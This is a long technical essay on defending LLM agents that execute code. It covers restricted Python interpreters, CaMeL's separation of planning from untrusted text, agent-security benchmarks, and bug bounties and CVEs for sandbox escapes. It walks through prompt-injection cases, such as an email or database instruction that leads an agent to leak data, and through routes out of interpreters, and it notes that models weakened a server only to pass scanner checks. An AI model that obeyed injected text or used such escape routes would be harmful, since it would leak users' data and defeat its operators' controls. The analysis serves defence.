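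Shinde and colleagues sent STELP's feedback to Llama 3.3 70B and asked for a safe version of each program. The model repaired 90.2% of the programs in under two retries, while about 8% needed more than ten. This hints at how easily a model can adapt, but the researchers asked the model only to remove the flaw. An attacker could use the same loop to keep the harm and change only what STELP rejects, which would have been a much harder test.

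Despite the perfect score, Shinde and colleagues recommend using STELP alongside other defences. This seems right. The result shows that a narrow allowlist stops crude and accidental misuse in small programs, but the other defences would have to deal with attackers who study the list.

### The comparison with CodeShield

CodeShield looks for insecure coding practices in eight programming languages (Meta, *CodeShield*). A quick scan takes under 100 milliseconds, and suspicious code gets a second scan that takes about 300 milliseconds. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) presents CodeShield as one of three guardrails, alongside a detector for attacks in prompts and an auditor of the agent's reasoning.

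CodeShield is mainly meant to keep insecure code out of software. For example, a flaw in a website's database queries does no harm until somebody exploits it, and CodeShield tries to catch the flaw before then. STELP has to decide whether a program may run now. An endless loop is important to that decision, but there is little reason for a security scanner to check for one.

Shinde and colleagues report that CodeShield covers only 2 of the 12 types in the benchmark. They list three more types that both systems cover, but the benchmark has no programs of those types. Two of the three are the flaw in database queries and the use of a weak hash function, such as MD5, to protect passwords. STELP's test configuration permits the module `hashlib`, which contains MD5, so STELP would presumably let a program that protects passwords with MD5 run.

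The 68% is also odd, because the two types that CodeShield supposedly covers contain only 80 programs, or 17% of the total. The paper doesn't explain how CodeShield blocked so many others. Perhaps Llama put something obviously dangerous, such as `eval`, into many programs, regardless of which flaw it was supposed to insert.

Other tests of CodeShield give very different figures. Meta's researchers checked its detector by hand on 50 pieces of generated code per language. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports their results: the detector found 79% of the insecure code, and 96% of its warnings were correct, though they call it "not a panacea". In an outside test in *Poison with Style* (2026), CodeShield caught none of the insecure code for three types of flaw and about 74% for a fourth. No outside group appears to have published a test of STELP.

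### Why scanners and allowlists fail differently on new code

A scanner is a kind of denylist, so it misses a new way to delete files until somebody writes a rule for it. An allowlist blocks anything not on its list, including harmless code. For example, STELP's test configuration would not allow an agent to import Python's `json` module to read a tool's reply.

Tests of other scanners show how quickly their rules go out of date. GuardDog, which looks for malicious Python packages, found 94.4% of them in the main test in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) but only 68.1% in a set of newer packages. Some scanners also miss most flaws in simple programs. In *PyFlow* (2026), a pattern-based tool called DevSkim found only 8.3% of the flaws in small test programs, though it raised no false alarms.

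A denylist can also refuse harmless code. ModelScan, which checks files that contain AI models, forbids the function `getattr`. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), this rule caused 16 false alarms because ordinary models use `getattr` too. ModelScan still missed nine malicious files, partly because of gaps in its denylist.

An allowlist can also weaken over time, because each complaint about a refused program gives the developer a reason to permit something else. After a year, it may be much longer than the version that scored 100%, and the old score no longer applies.

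### A more convincing test

Recent benchmarks for running risky code mostly test something else. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveys the field and describes three of them:

- SandboxEscapeBench tests whether models can break out of containers.
- RedCode tests whether agents agree to write or run harmful code.
- SandboxEval runs malicious programs in an environment for testing AI models, looking for data leaks, changed files and network access.

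SandboxEval comes closest, but it doesn't test a restricted language either. Still, a test of translators could borrow from all three.

A benchmark should test a configuration that was fixed in advance. The testers would give the developers some sample tasks and reveal the rest only after the developers had published their configuration. These held-out tasks should resemble an agent's real work, with files to read and tools to call.

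Each harmful program in a benchmark should be paired with a harmless one that uses the same operations. The harmful program might send a sales report to a stranger, while the harmless one sends it to the customer who asked for it. A translator that refuses both has not told them apart. The test programs in *PyFlow* come in similar pairs, one flawed and one corrected. The 796 labelled findings in *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for scanners, include 120 traps, which are pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe.

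The testers should also confirm that each attack works in ordinary Python. For *RedCode* (2024), Guo, Liu and colleagues ran every risky program in a container and edited it until it worked as intended. Without this step, a benchmark can contain many attacks that don't work. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* describes a set of 84 supposedly malicious files, of which 23 ran without doing anything harmful. Generated attacks may not even be valid code. In *SandboxEval* (2025), small models, now long out of date, produced valid programs only 40% of the time after the researchers removed the explanations mixed in with the code.

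Testers should score the results by what happened outside the program, not just by the error message. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), the paper behind SandboxEscapeBench, does this safely by running the container inside a virtual machine and placing a secret file in that machine, outside the container. A model that obtains the secret must have escaped the container, but it is still inside the virtual machine. A test of STELP or Monty could similarly put the secret outside the restricted language, and also record every network connection and database change.

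Guo and colleagues distinguish between refusals, failed attempts and successful attacks. A translator needs one more category, because it may stop a program too late. For the program that adds up three prices, sends a report and then tries to open `/etc/passwd`, the outcomes would be:

| Outcome | What the testers would find |
|---|---|
| Refused at the start | no report sent, file unopened |
| Stopped partway | report sent, file unopened |
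| Failed by itself | an ordinary error, such as a wrong argument |
| Attack succeeded | contents of the file in the program's output |

InjectedHumanEval groups the first three as "blocked". Such a score can be misleading, as Lunghi and colleagues found when they used scanner warnings to guide models towards safer code. In one benchmark, the task required a web server to accept outside connections, but a scanner rule flagged the setting that allowed them. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. Fewer attacks then succeeded, but only because nobody could reach the server.

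The test needs attackers who adapt. They should have the translator's source code, configuration and error messages, since a real attacker can often get these. Both people and the strongest available models should attack the translator, with a fixed number of attempts, and the testers should publish how many attempts the first success took. If the developers then fix the gaps, the testers need new attacks for the new version, because the old ones will fail even if the fix blocks nothing else.

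## Attacks that use only permitted operations

A translator can work perfectly and still let an agent do harm, because the harm may not need anything outside the safe subset. Suppose an assistant has two host functions. `read_email` returns the latest email from a given person, and `send_email` sends something to an address. The user asks the assistant to forward a tax bill from the accountant to Sam, and the model writes this:

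```python
email = read_email("accountant")
send_email("sam@example.com", email.attachment)
```

With two different strings, the program sends a medical letter to a stranger:

```python
email = read_email("doctor")
send_email("sam@example.org", email.attachment)
```

The model might write the second program because it mixed up two names, or because an email contained an attacker's instructions. STELP, RestrictedPython, Quasar and Monty would all run this program if the host offered these functions, because it has the same syntax and makes the same permitted calls as the first.

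A guard could limit `send_email` to the user's contacts, but the assistant could still send the letter to Sam or to the user's employer. The second program is wrong only because the user asked for something else, and the user's request isn't part of the program.

Monty can't prevent attacks that use only permitted operations, which is why Pydantic warns that it "cannot guarantee that what you handed it is safe". Operating-system isolation doesn't prevent them either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected prompt can still leak data in a plausible email if the system permits outgoing mail.

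### Planning without reading the emails

Most agents put the user's request and the emails they read into the same prompt, so text in an email can change what the model does next. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids this by using two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes the whole program, but never sees an email. A quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted text, but it can't call tools and only returns data to the program. The design builds on an idea that Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces to a 2023 blog post.

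Suppose the user adds that Sam's new address is in Sam's last email. The privileged model could write:

```python
bill = read_email("accountant").attachment
message = read_email("Sam")
address = query_quarantined_llm("Find Sam's new address", message)
send_email(address, bill)
```

If an attacker has hidden an instruction in Sam's email to forward the doctor's letter too, only the quarantined model reads that email, and it can't add a call to the existing program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

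The attacker can still change the data. The quarantined model might return the attacker's address instead of Sam's, and the last line would then send the bill there. Willison's original design had this weakness, and CaMeL adds labels to deal with it.

### Labels on every value

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter for a restricted version of Python. Like STELP, the interpreter parses the program and runs it one node of the syntax tree at a time. It also attaches labels to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. When the program computes a new value from old ones, the new value inherits their labels. In the example, the labels might be:

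| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `bill` | the accountant's email | the user, the accountant |
| `message` | Sam's email | the user, Sam |
| `address` | Sam's email, the quarantined model | the user, Sam |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a policy. For `send_email`, the policy might require that the address comes from a trusted source and that its owner is allowed to read the attachment. The call in the example meets neither requirement, because the address came from an email and Sam isn't allowed to read the bill. CaMeL can then ask the user to approve the call.

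It would ask even if the address was Sam's, because a label records where an address came from, not whether it is correct. The user could avoid the question by typing the address into the request and marking Sam as a reader of the accountant's emails.

The rule about readers is useful when the privileged model makes a mistake. CaMeL trusts what this model writes into the program, so a rule about the source of the address would not stop the earlier program that sends the doctor's letter to `sam@example.org`. The rule about readers would stop it if the labels are detailed enough, but if the user has marked Sam as a reader of all emails, the assistant can still send Sam the wrong one.

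Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, expect the same kind of failure in their own system, which checks every outgoing action against a policy. They don't claim that every allowed action is what the user meant, and they note that a coarse policy can permit an action involving the wrong person or object.

CaMeL's interpreter can also lose track of a label. Consider these lines:

```python
is_urgent = False
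if "urgent" in message:
    is_urgent = True
```

If the message doesn't contain the word, the last line never runs, and `is_urgent` keeps the trusted label of the constant `False` even though its value depends on the message. Garby and colleagues found this gap, and Peters-Gill and colleagues report that their own extension of CaMeL has it too. Like Schneider's monitors, the interpreter observes only a single run. It could reduce the problem by relabelling all the variables that the skipped branch would have changed, which it can often identify from the syntax tree.

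*Operationalizing CaMeL* attributes such problems partly to Python, whose exceptions and changeable types make it hard to predict where data will go. It proposes a special language with bounded loops and simple conditions instead. Quasar's language nearly fits this description, though Mell and colleagues use it for other features. TACIT, the Scala system from EPFL, uses types to check similar rules before the program starts.

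### How CaMeL did on AgentDojo

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, but also that prompt injection is not fully solved. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested CaMeL independently on 57 of the benchmark's tasks, with 389 combinations of a task and an attack for each model. They used attacks that adapted to each defence over several rounds:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, CaMeL |
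|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The task figures come from runs without an attack.

With GPT-4o-mini, adapting the attacks raised their success rate against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, from 0% to 28%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded with the same model, before or after adapting. This makes sense because a filter has to recognise the attacker's wording, while CaMeL keeps the text away from the model that plans.

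All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL involved travel tasks. Ma and colleagues don't say why, but perhaps the agent repeated an attacker's hotel recommendation, as happened in TACIT's single failure.

CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 25 to 51 percentage points, the largest loss of the ten defences on four of the five models. Most of these models are small and cheap, and stronger ones seem to lose less. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 points across five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

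Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the model had to write the program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step in response to a tool's reply, but a CaMeL program can only follow branches that the privileged model wrote in advance. The model also needs the format of each reply beforehand, so they added these formats to the tool descriptions.

Almost no attacks succeeded against CaMeL even when it ran without any policies, so the labels could not block a call. In a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. A low score on AgentDojo is therefore good evidence for keeping the planning model away from untrusted text, but it provides little evidence about how well the labels work.

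AgentDojo may also be too easy for the newest models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 of its attacks without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show general resistance, since attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model they tried.

### When one agent instructs another

The 0.2% of attacks that still worked all exploited the step where one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asks them to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. One agent reads the database, another sends messages, and a coordinator tells both what to do.

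An attacker has put an instruction into the database, asking for a copy of the data at an outside address. The first agent and the coordinator treat it as data and follow their original programs. The coordinator then writes an instruction for the messaging agent:

```python
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie via Slack: {summary}")
```

The summary contains the attacker's text. The messaging agent treats everything it receives from the coordinator as a request from its user, so its privileged model reads the text and writes a program that also emails the data to the attacker.

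To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues split the call into two parts. The privileged model reads only the instruction, and the summary arrives separately as a variable the model can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agents' task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was about 3 percentage points lower than with ordinary CaMeL.

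A developer who uses Monty or STELP could make the same mistake with a single host function. If the function passes its argument to another agent as a request, text from an email can become an instruction again, even though the program that called the function used only permitted operations.

### Web agents that write the program first

Web pages are full of text from strangers, such as reviews, comments and advertisements. Most web agents look at a page, choose a click, look at the result and choose again, so they read this text just before every decision. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that web agents should instead write a complete program before they see any page. Suppose a user wants the best-rated headphones under $200:

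```python
items = search("headphones", max_price=200)
best = max(items, key=lambda item: item.rating)
add_to_cart(best)
```

No model reads the pages while this program runs, so an instruction hidden in a review has no effect. But the program can't answer a request for the headphones that reviewers find most comfortable, because that requires understanding the reviews. The more the developer lets such a program do, the more tasks it can handle and the more an attacker can influence:

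| What the program may contain | What an attacker's text can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary code only | Change the values that the code reads |
| Calls to a quarantined model | Also mislead that model, for example into picking the wrong headphones |
| New code that a model writes after reading a page | Make the agent do anything its functions permit |

Piet and colleagues recommend allowing calls to a quarantined model. The interpreter would check that each answer has the expected type and would block `exec` and `eval`, so that an answer can never run as code. The type check doesn't establish whether the answer is true. If a program approves software changes whenever the quarantined model classifies them as valid, an attacker only has to get the model to misclassify one change.

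Piet and colleagues manually sorted the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, to estimate how many would fit this approach. They judged that ordinary code would be enough for 699 tasks (81%) and that the other 161 (19%) would also need a quarantined model. None needed a new plan partway through. Ordinary code was enough for 91% of the tasks on GitLab, a site for software projects, but for only 2 of the 23 tasks on Wikipedia.

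These figures are an upper limit, because nobody ran an agent on the tasks and the sorting assumed that every website offers a complete set of functions. WebArena's discussion forum offers the functions needed for only 33% of its 129 tasks.

The choice of benchmark also matters. A model can't write a program in advance for a request such as "read my emails and complete all the action items inside them", because the emails determine what to do. WebArena has no such tasks, but Ma and colleagues found several in AgentDojo and more in a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, where these tasks made up 114 of the 560 combinations of task and attack. Undefended agents are also most vulnerable on these tasks. On AgentDojo, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified everything.

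If a website has no suitable functions, a developer could have a model explore the site and write them. Piet and colleagues warn that the model might then read an attacker's instructions on a page and write a `get_reviews` function that secretly sends data elsewhere. Every program that later called this function would leak data, however carefully the agent wrote the program. They recommend having a person review such functions or automatically checking that each one does only what its description says.

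An agent without functions to call has to operate the screen by clicking. Policies for clicks are hard to write because `click(300, 450)` might open a picture or delete an account, whereas `send_email` always sends an email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) extended CaMeL to such agents. The agents' programs query a quarantined model about what is on the screen before acting, and include branches for many possible answers. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo.

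On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, this method kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps, but could use misleading content on the screen to make the program take the wrong branch. For example, a program with a branch for closing cookie notices might click an advertisement that looks like one.

### Asking the user

If a policy can't decide whether a call is safe, the host can ask the user. But people who have to approve every step may start to approve everything. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a fake email while jet-lagged.

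Quasar reduces the number of interruptions by collecting calls and asking about them together. Mell and colleagues describe an algorithm that works roughly like this:

```
while any calls are ready:
    show the user all the calls that are ready
    if the user rejects them, stop the program
    start the calls
    put the results into the program and simplify it as far as possible
```

A call is ready when the values of all its arguments are known. Take a program that forwards the latest email from each of three people to Dev:

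```python
for name in ["Ana", "Ben", "Cara"]:
    email = read_email(name)
    send_email("Dev", email)
```

In ordinary Python, a host that required approval for each call would interrupt the user six times. Quasar would interrupt the user twice, because it can unroll the loop before it runs any calls. All three calls to `read_email` are ready at once, so the user approves them together. When the emails arrive, the three calls to `send_email` become ready, and the user approves those together too.

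If the emails had to go out in order, each `send_email` would have to wait for the one before it. Quasar would then prompt the user about each one separately, for a total of four interruptions.

Mell and colleagues counted how many approvals the same programs would need in Python and in Quasar:

| Benchmark | What the programs do | Fewer approval requests |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | answer 1,000 questions about images | 26% |
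| AgentDojo | handle emails, payments and similar jobs | 26% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | answer 80 research questions from many documents | 97% |

Results vary widely within the first two averages. On AgentDojo, Quasar could combine calls in only 57% of the tasks, and for those tasks the number of requests fell by 44%. The research questions benefit much more because their programs make many independent calls. With a 97% reduction, a program that would have needed 100 approvals needs about three.

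For security, AgentDojo's 26% is a better guide than the research benchmark's 97% to the calls that users should review. AgentDojo's tools can send emails and move money. Most calls in the research benchmark have another language model read part of a document, and a host would rarely need a person's permission for that.

The experiment also involved no users, so it measured how often a host would interrupt somebody but not whether that person would make better decisions. Seeing several emails in one list might make an unfamiliar address stand out, or it might encourage the user to skim. Researchers could test this by adding harmful calls to the lists and counting how many of them users notice.

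Rejecting a batch stops the whole program. A user who objects to one of 40 emails therefore has to give up the other 39, which is a reason to approve them all. Earlier batches may already have taken effect. Letting users reject single calls would help, but the rest of the program would have to work without the results of the rejected calls.

CaMeL's labels could make the lists of calls easier to judge by showing the user where data came from. For example, a list could show that the address in "Send the bill to this address" came from an email. The host could also use the labels to leave out calls that the policy already allows, so that the user sees only the doubtful ones.

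Finally, the host must carry out exactly what the user approved. Ma and Schmid ensure this with a code computed from the full request, including the recipient and the version of the document. A separate program recomputes the code just before acting. If an attacker has changed the recipient in the meantime, the codes don't match and the program doesn't send the email.

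## Fuzzing, bug bounties and published vulnerabilities

Approval requests, labels and policies all take effect when a program calls a host function. A program that escapes the restricted language can act without calling one, so these controls work only as long as the language confines the program. Security researchers have broken out of several restricted languages, and the published records show which assumption was wrong each time. Most of the flaws have a CVE number, which identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue.

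Some escapes happened because the checks missed a way to reach a forbidden operation. Others happened because a permitted module or file gave the program more access than the developer had intended. The rest came from bugs in the interpreter, which can let a program escape even if every check is correct.

### Checks that missed a route

smolagents, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, is for building agents that act by writing Python. Unless the developer chooses otherwise, it runs their code with its own interpreter inside the host's Python process. Like STELP, this interpreter parses the program and then works through the syntax tree one node at a time, and it permits only listed imports. But the numbers, strings and lists in the program are still ordinary Python objects, and their attributes lead to the rest of the process.

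The interpreter therefore has to block attributes like `__class__`, whose names begin and end with double underscores. OSV's *Sandbox escape in smolagents Local Python execution environment via dunder attributes* (2025) reports that it blocked them incompletely. The flaw, CVE-2025-9959, affected every version before 1.21.0, and its severity rating works out at 7.6 out of 10. An attacker first had to use prompt injection to make the agent write the harmful code, but this requirement offers little reassurance because prompt injection is one of the main reasons to restrict the code.

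RestrictedPython has had similar gaps, even though its maintainers have had two decades to look for them. In CVE-2023-37271, a program could use generators to reach the interpreter's records of running functions. The fix added the rule against `gi_frame`. In CVE-2023-41039, RestrictedPython already refused the best-known string formatting method, but a program could use others to bypass the guard on attribute lookups. A year later, CVE-2024-47532 involved an attribute that a newer version of Python had added to its error objects.

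n8n, a tool for connecting online services into automated workflows, lets users add short pieces of JavaScript and Python, and checks the code before running it. Both checks had gaps, which n8n fixed in early 2026. The JavaScript check didn't account for an outdated statement that the language still accepts (CVE-2026-1470). With the Python check, an attacker could combine string formatting with exceptions to get past it (CVE-2026-0863).

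String formatting caused trouble for n8n more than two years after RestrictedPython's maintainers warned about it. Anyone who writes a new checker for Python has to know all these old escape routes, and new versions of Python keep adding more. STELP has to deal with the same attributes. Until someone outside Capital One tests it, smolagents' record is the best available indication of what such a test might find.

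### Permitted modules and files that exposed too much

An earlier flaw in smolagents let attackers run any code on the host by exploiting modules and functions on the allowlist, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*. smolagents checked programs before and during execution, but neither check prevented this.

An allowlist of modules can fail because a Python module can give access to the modules it imports. For example, if a developer permits a charting module that has imported a module for saving files, the second module is an attribute of the first, and a program may be able to use it to reach the file functions. NVIDIA's engineers used a gap of this kind to get past the filter in a data-analysis tool. The developer therefore has to review everything a permitted module contains or imports, and repeat the review whenever the module changes.

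Hugging Face fixed this flaw in version 1.17.0 but did not fix the incomplete attribute check until version 1.21.0, so even developers who updated promptly remained exposed to the second flaw in the meantime.

Monty is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't load Python's own modules. A program that imports `json` gets a version that Pydantic wrote for Monty, with no links to the host's modules. But the host can still make a mistake in what it lets the program use, as Pydantic found in its first bounty contest.

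In April 2026 Pydantic opened a public server that ran anyone's Python code in Monty, with no other sandbox around it. It offered $5,000 to the first person to read a secret on the server. Several people soon thought they had found the secret in a file, but another contestant had written that file. Pydantic traced the mix-up to the code that handled Monty's file requests. The developer of that code had misused `OSAccess`, a confusing class they had written themselves.

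The fault was in the host, which let contestants read what others had written. The interpreter had correctly passed the file requests to the host. In a real product, a mistake like this could show one customer's files to another. Pydantic paid $300 to Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE, who was the first to identify a weakness in the server's file system, although it didn't reveal the real secret.

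### The bug that won the first Monty bounty

Owen Kwan of the security firm Veria Labs won the $5,000 less than 48 hours after the contest began. Kwan ran code outside Monty's restrictions and read the secret from an environment variable, a setting that the operating system gives to a process. Hewitt explains in *Hack Monty* (2026) that the attack depended on two mistakes in the interpreter.

One was in the way Monty frees memory. Its usual method, counting the references to each object, doesn't work for objects that refer to each other:

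```python
a = []
b = [a]
a.append(b)
```

Each list now contains the other, so neither count can reach zero, even after the program has finished with both. Monty therefore also has a garbage collector, which starts from a set of objects known to be in use and follows their references to other objects. It treats any object it can't reach this way as unused and frees the memory.

This works only if the starting set is complete, but Monty's could omit an object that the interpreter was still using. The collector would then free that object in the middle of an operation, and an attacker could put other data in its place.

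The other mistake was in a section of `unsafe` Rust, where the compiler can't enforce all of Rust's usual protections. Rust normally prevents one part of a program from changing data while another part is reading it. This is awkward for a Python interpreter because Python objects form one large web of references. To add one list's items to another, for example, the interpreter has to read one part of the web while changing another.

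Rust has safe tools for this, but they would have made Monty slower and more complicated, so Pydantic's programmers wrote their own mechanism. It relied on Monty running only one thread and on objects never changing their type. They documented these assumptions and tested the code with Miri, a tool that detects memory errors in Rust programs. But the assumption about types was true only if the garbage collector worked correctly. When the collector freed an object too early and new data took its place, the interpreter went on treating it as the old object.

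Either mistake alone would probably have done much less damage. Hewitt writes that if the `unsafe` code had been ordinary Rust, Monty would likely have detected that the object had the wrong type and shut down. An attacker could have used the shutdown to interrupt a service, but almost certainly not to take it over. If the collector had been correct, the object would not have changed.

Pydantic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16 by adding the missing objects to the collector's starting set, then reviewed the rest of the `unsafe` code. Hewitt was confident that no other memory errors remained, but acknowledged that the collector's design doesn't by itself prevent a later change to Monty from leaving out an object again.

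Translators that use Python's ordinary interpreter are also exposed to such bugs. RestrictedPython withdrew `except*` because of CVE-2025-22153, a bug that could make the interpreter treat one type of object as another. The construct was harmless by design, but the interpreter ran it incorrectly.

### What a million attempts can show

Hewitt writes that over a million attacks exposed only one such vulnerability, and calls this "a testament to the design choices" in Monty. The server received almost 1.5 million requests, but they came from about 650 internet addresses, an average of 2,300 each. Scripts must have sent most of them, and many were probably small variations on the same idea. People submitted 65 reports, and Pydantic paid for two.

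The time to the first escape is more informative. Before the contest, Pydantic wrote that people seemed to have tried hard to break out of Monty and that none had succeeded, but added that "real hardness comes with time and stress". With a prize and a public target, the first escape took two days. Monty is open-source, so Kwan may have studied the code beforehand, but a real attacker could do that too.

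Fuzzing tests a program with huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and checks for signs of a fault, such as a crash. It can try far more inputs than a contest can. *Extending LLM capabilities by securely executing code* (Michaud, 2024) describes how Moveworks, which makes an assistant for office workers, used fuzzing to test a restricted form of Python. The assistant's language model wrote code for calculations, such as the total revenue from customers who had renewed their contracts.

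Moveworks combined several of the methods that later systems use. It permitted only certain operations in the syntax tree and ran them with its own interpreter, in a process that it destroyed afterwards. It also replaced Python's basic types with its own. A string in a program was therefore not an ordinary Python string, which presumably removed many of the dangerous attributes. The limits were tight:

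| Resource | Limit |
|---|---|
| Operations | 8,192 |
| Running time | 8.2 seconds |
| Size of a string | 4,096 |
| Size of an integer | 4,294,967,296 |

The engineers tested this system with Domato, a fuzzer that Google's security researchers built for web browsers. Domato generates programs from a grammar that the tester supplies, because the parser would reject nearly all purely random text. The grammar might define a loop as the word `for`, a name, the word `in`, a list and some statements, and each of those statements could be another loop. Domato makes random choices at every step, which produces strange programs that the parser still accepts.

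After more than 100 million lines, Moveworks had found one vulnerability, which it fixed. Michaud also reports full coverage, which normally means that the tests ran every part of the code at least once. That is a useful minimum, but it doesn't mean that they tried every combination. Monty's bug, for example, occurred only when the garbage collector ran at the wrong moment during another operation. A fuzzer could run both pieces of code thousands of times without triggering the bug.

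A fuzzer must also detect failures. A crash is easy to detect, but a program that reads somebody else's data may finish normally, so testers have to add a check for that, such as searching every output for a planted secret. Michaud doesn't describe the vulnerability or explain how Moveworks would have noticed a silent leak. The company also started a private bug bounty, which makes sense because people can look for combinations that random choices miss.

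### Two more rounds and a stable release

Pydantic opened a second contest at the end of May 2026 and doubled the prize to $10,000. Hugging Face and Prefect, which both use Monty, helped pay for it. Hugging Face runs model-written code in Monty on one of its own servers, although it also makes smolagents. Prefect's FastMCP uses Monty by default for code that combines several tools.

According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody escaped this time or read either of the two secrets, one in a file and the other in an environment variable. Contestants reported crashes and cases where the resource limits didn't work properly. These reports earned no money under the rules, so contestants had little reason to look for more such problems. The contest is therefore better evidence about escapes than about attacks that only make a service unavailable.

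The strength of the evidence about escapes is also hard to judge because Pydantic hasn't published how many people took part or how long they tried. The rules may have discouraged some experts. Pydantic warned contestants that anyone could watch their submissions on a public page, including the code and the sender's internet address, so somebody close to a solution would have been showing it to rivals. Contestants could attach a coded signature to prove who had come first, but someone with a valuable attack might still have preferred to keep it private.

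After the first round, Pydantic pointed out that 1.5 million requests don't cover everything an attacker could try, and it didn't claim that Monty was free of bugs.

The contests also couldn't test the host functions of a real agent. When a contestant's program called a host function, the server paused the program and sent the request to the contestant's own computer, which supplied the result. In a real agent, the function would run in the host, and an attacker would probably look for a carelessly written one before searching for a memory error in the interpreter.

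Monty has had at least one independent review outside the contests. For *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code examine the May 2026 version. Unsupported features generally produced ordinary errors and didn't affect the host, and the resource limits seemed to work. The review was short and wasn't a sustained attack, but it didn't depend on Pydantic's own tests.

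The third and last contest ran in August, with a prize of up to $20,000. By then, Pydantic had moved Monty into a separate process and put it behind a server that contestants reached over the internet. Each contestant got a new process, but Pydantic's *Hack Monty* states that there was still no second sandbox. Programs could use 10 mebibytes of memory and run for five seconds, and each session lasted at most 20 seconds. These limits are reasonable for a public server, but they rule out attacks that need more memory or time, and a developer with looser settings would still face those attacks.

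This round also added targets. Contestants could earn money by crashing the server or by reaching a file outside a directory that Monty had permission to use. Pydantic appears not to have published the outcome. In November, its *Agent Sandboxes* mentioned only that the round had run through August, which doesn't show whether the round succeeded or failed.

As planned, Pydantic released a stable first version of Monty after this contest and dropped its warnings that Monty was too new to use. Pydantic (2026) lists version 1.7.0, from November 24, as "Production/Stable". Developers assign this label themselves, so it indicates that Pydantic considers Monty ready, not that outsiders have approved it. Monty now has a permanent bounty programme, and Pydantic asks people to report escapes privately.

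The current version of Monty also contains new code that nobody attacked in the earlier contests. Monty lacked classes, `match` statements and several standard modules when Pydantic published its first article, and has since gained many of them. The connection to remote workers now uses a different protocol from the one in the third contest.

### Which design is open to which failure

The same three kinds of mistake matter to different degrees in each design:

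| Design | A check misses a route | Something permitted exposes too much | The interpreter has a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| RestrictedPython, STELP, smolagents | The main danger, because the forbidden objects are in the same process | A serious danger if the program can use ordinary Python modules | Possible, because all three depend on Python's own interpreter |
| Quasar | A smaller danger, unless the host offers unrestricted attribute access | The main danger if the host offers whole libraries | A smaller danger in Quasar's few rules, but external functions still run in Python |
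| Monty | A small danger, because attributes inside Monty don't lead to the host's modules | Depends on the functions, objects and files that the host supplies | The main danger, because Pydantic had to write a large interpreter |

The number of published flaws isn't a fair way to rank these systems. RestrictedPython has been in use for more than 20 years, and prizes attracted attackers to Monty. STELP and Quasar have no comparable public record, probably because few outsiders have tried to break them.

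The kinds of failure also differ in how much skill it takes to exploit them. A missed route in Python is often easy to use once somebody has described it, because the attack consists of ordinary Python expressions. Turning a memory error into control of a process usually takes a specialist, so a first attack of this kind is less likely, but the specialist can publish or sell a working program for others to copy.

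When a checker misses an attribute, its developers can add the name to the list of forbidden ones, but another attribute may have the same problem. Leaving the host's objects out of the language removes that whole group of attacks. Developers then face fewer but harder questions about memory instead of many small questions about Python, and most of the memory questions concern a few sections of the interpreter that experts can examine closely.

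### The dispute over a second layer

In its first article about Monty, Pydantic argued that developers "probably don't need a full sandbox". It objected that developers usually start with a container or virtual machine that contains a complete operating system, then try to remove whatever is dangerous. They can get any network setting or file permission wrong, and each operating system has different controls. With Monty, a program starts with no access and the developer adds one function at a time, so forgetting a setting should leave the program with too little access rather than too much.

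This argument suits an agent that looks up a few records, adds some numbers and sends the result. Such an agent doesn't need a shell or a compiler. Samuel Colvin, the founder of Pydantic, makes the same point in a talk about agents that need only a little computing to combine their tools.

NVIDIA's engineers concluded the opposite, that isolation is mandatory for code written by a model. Their success against the data-analysis tool's filter is strong evidence against relying on a design like smolagents', and the two CVEs of 2025 add to that evidence. It doesn't apply directly to Monty, which has no ordinary Python libraries to exploit. However, the first bounty contest showed that Monty could fail for a different reason, giving the attacker access to everything the process could access.

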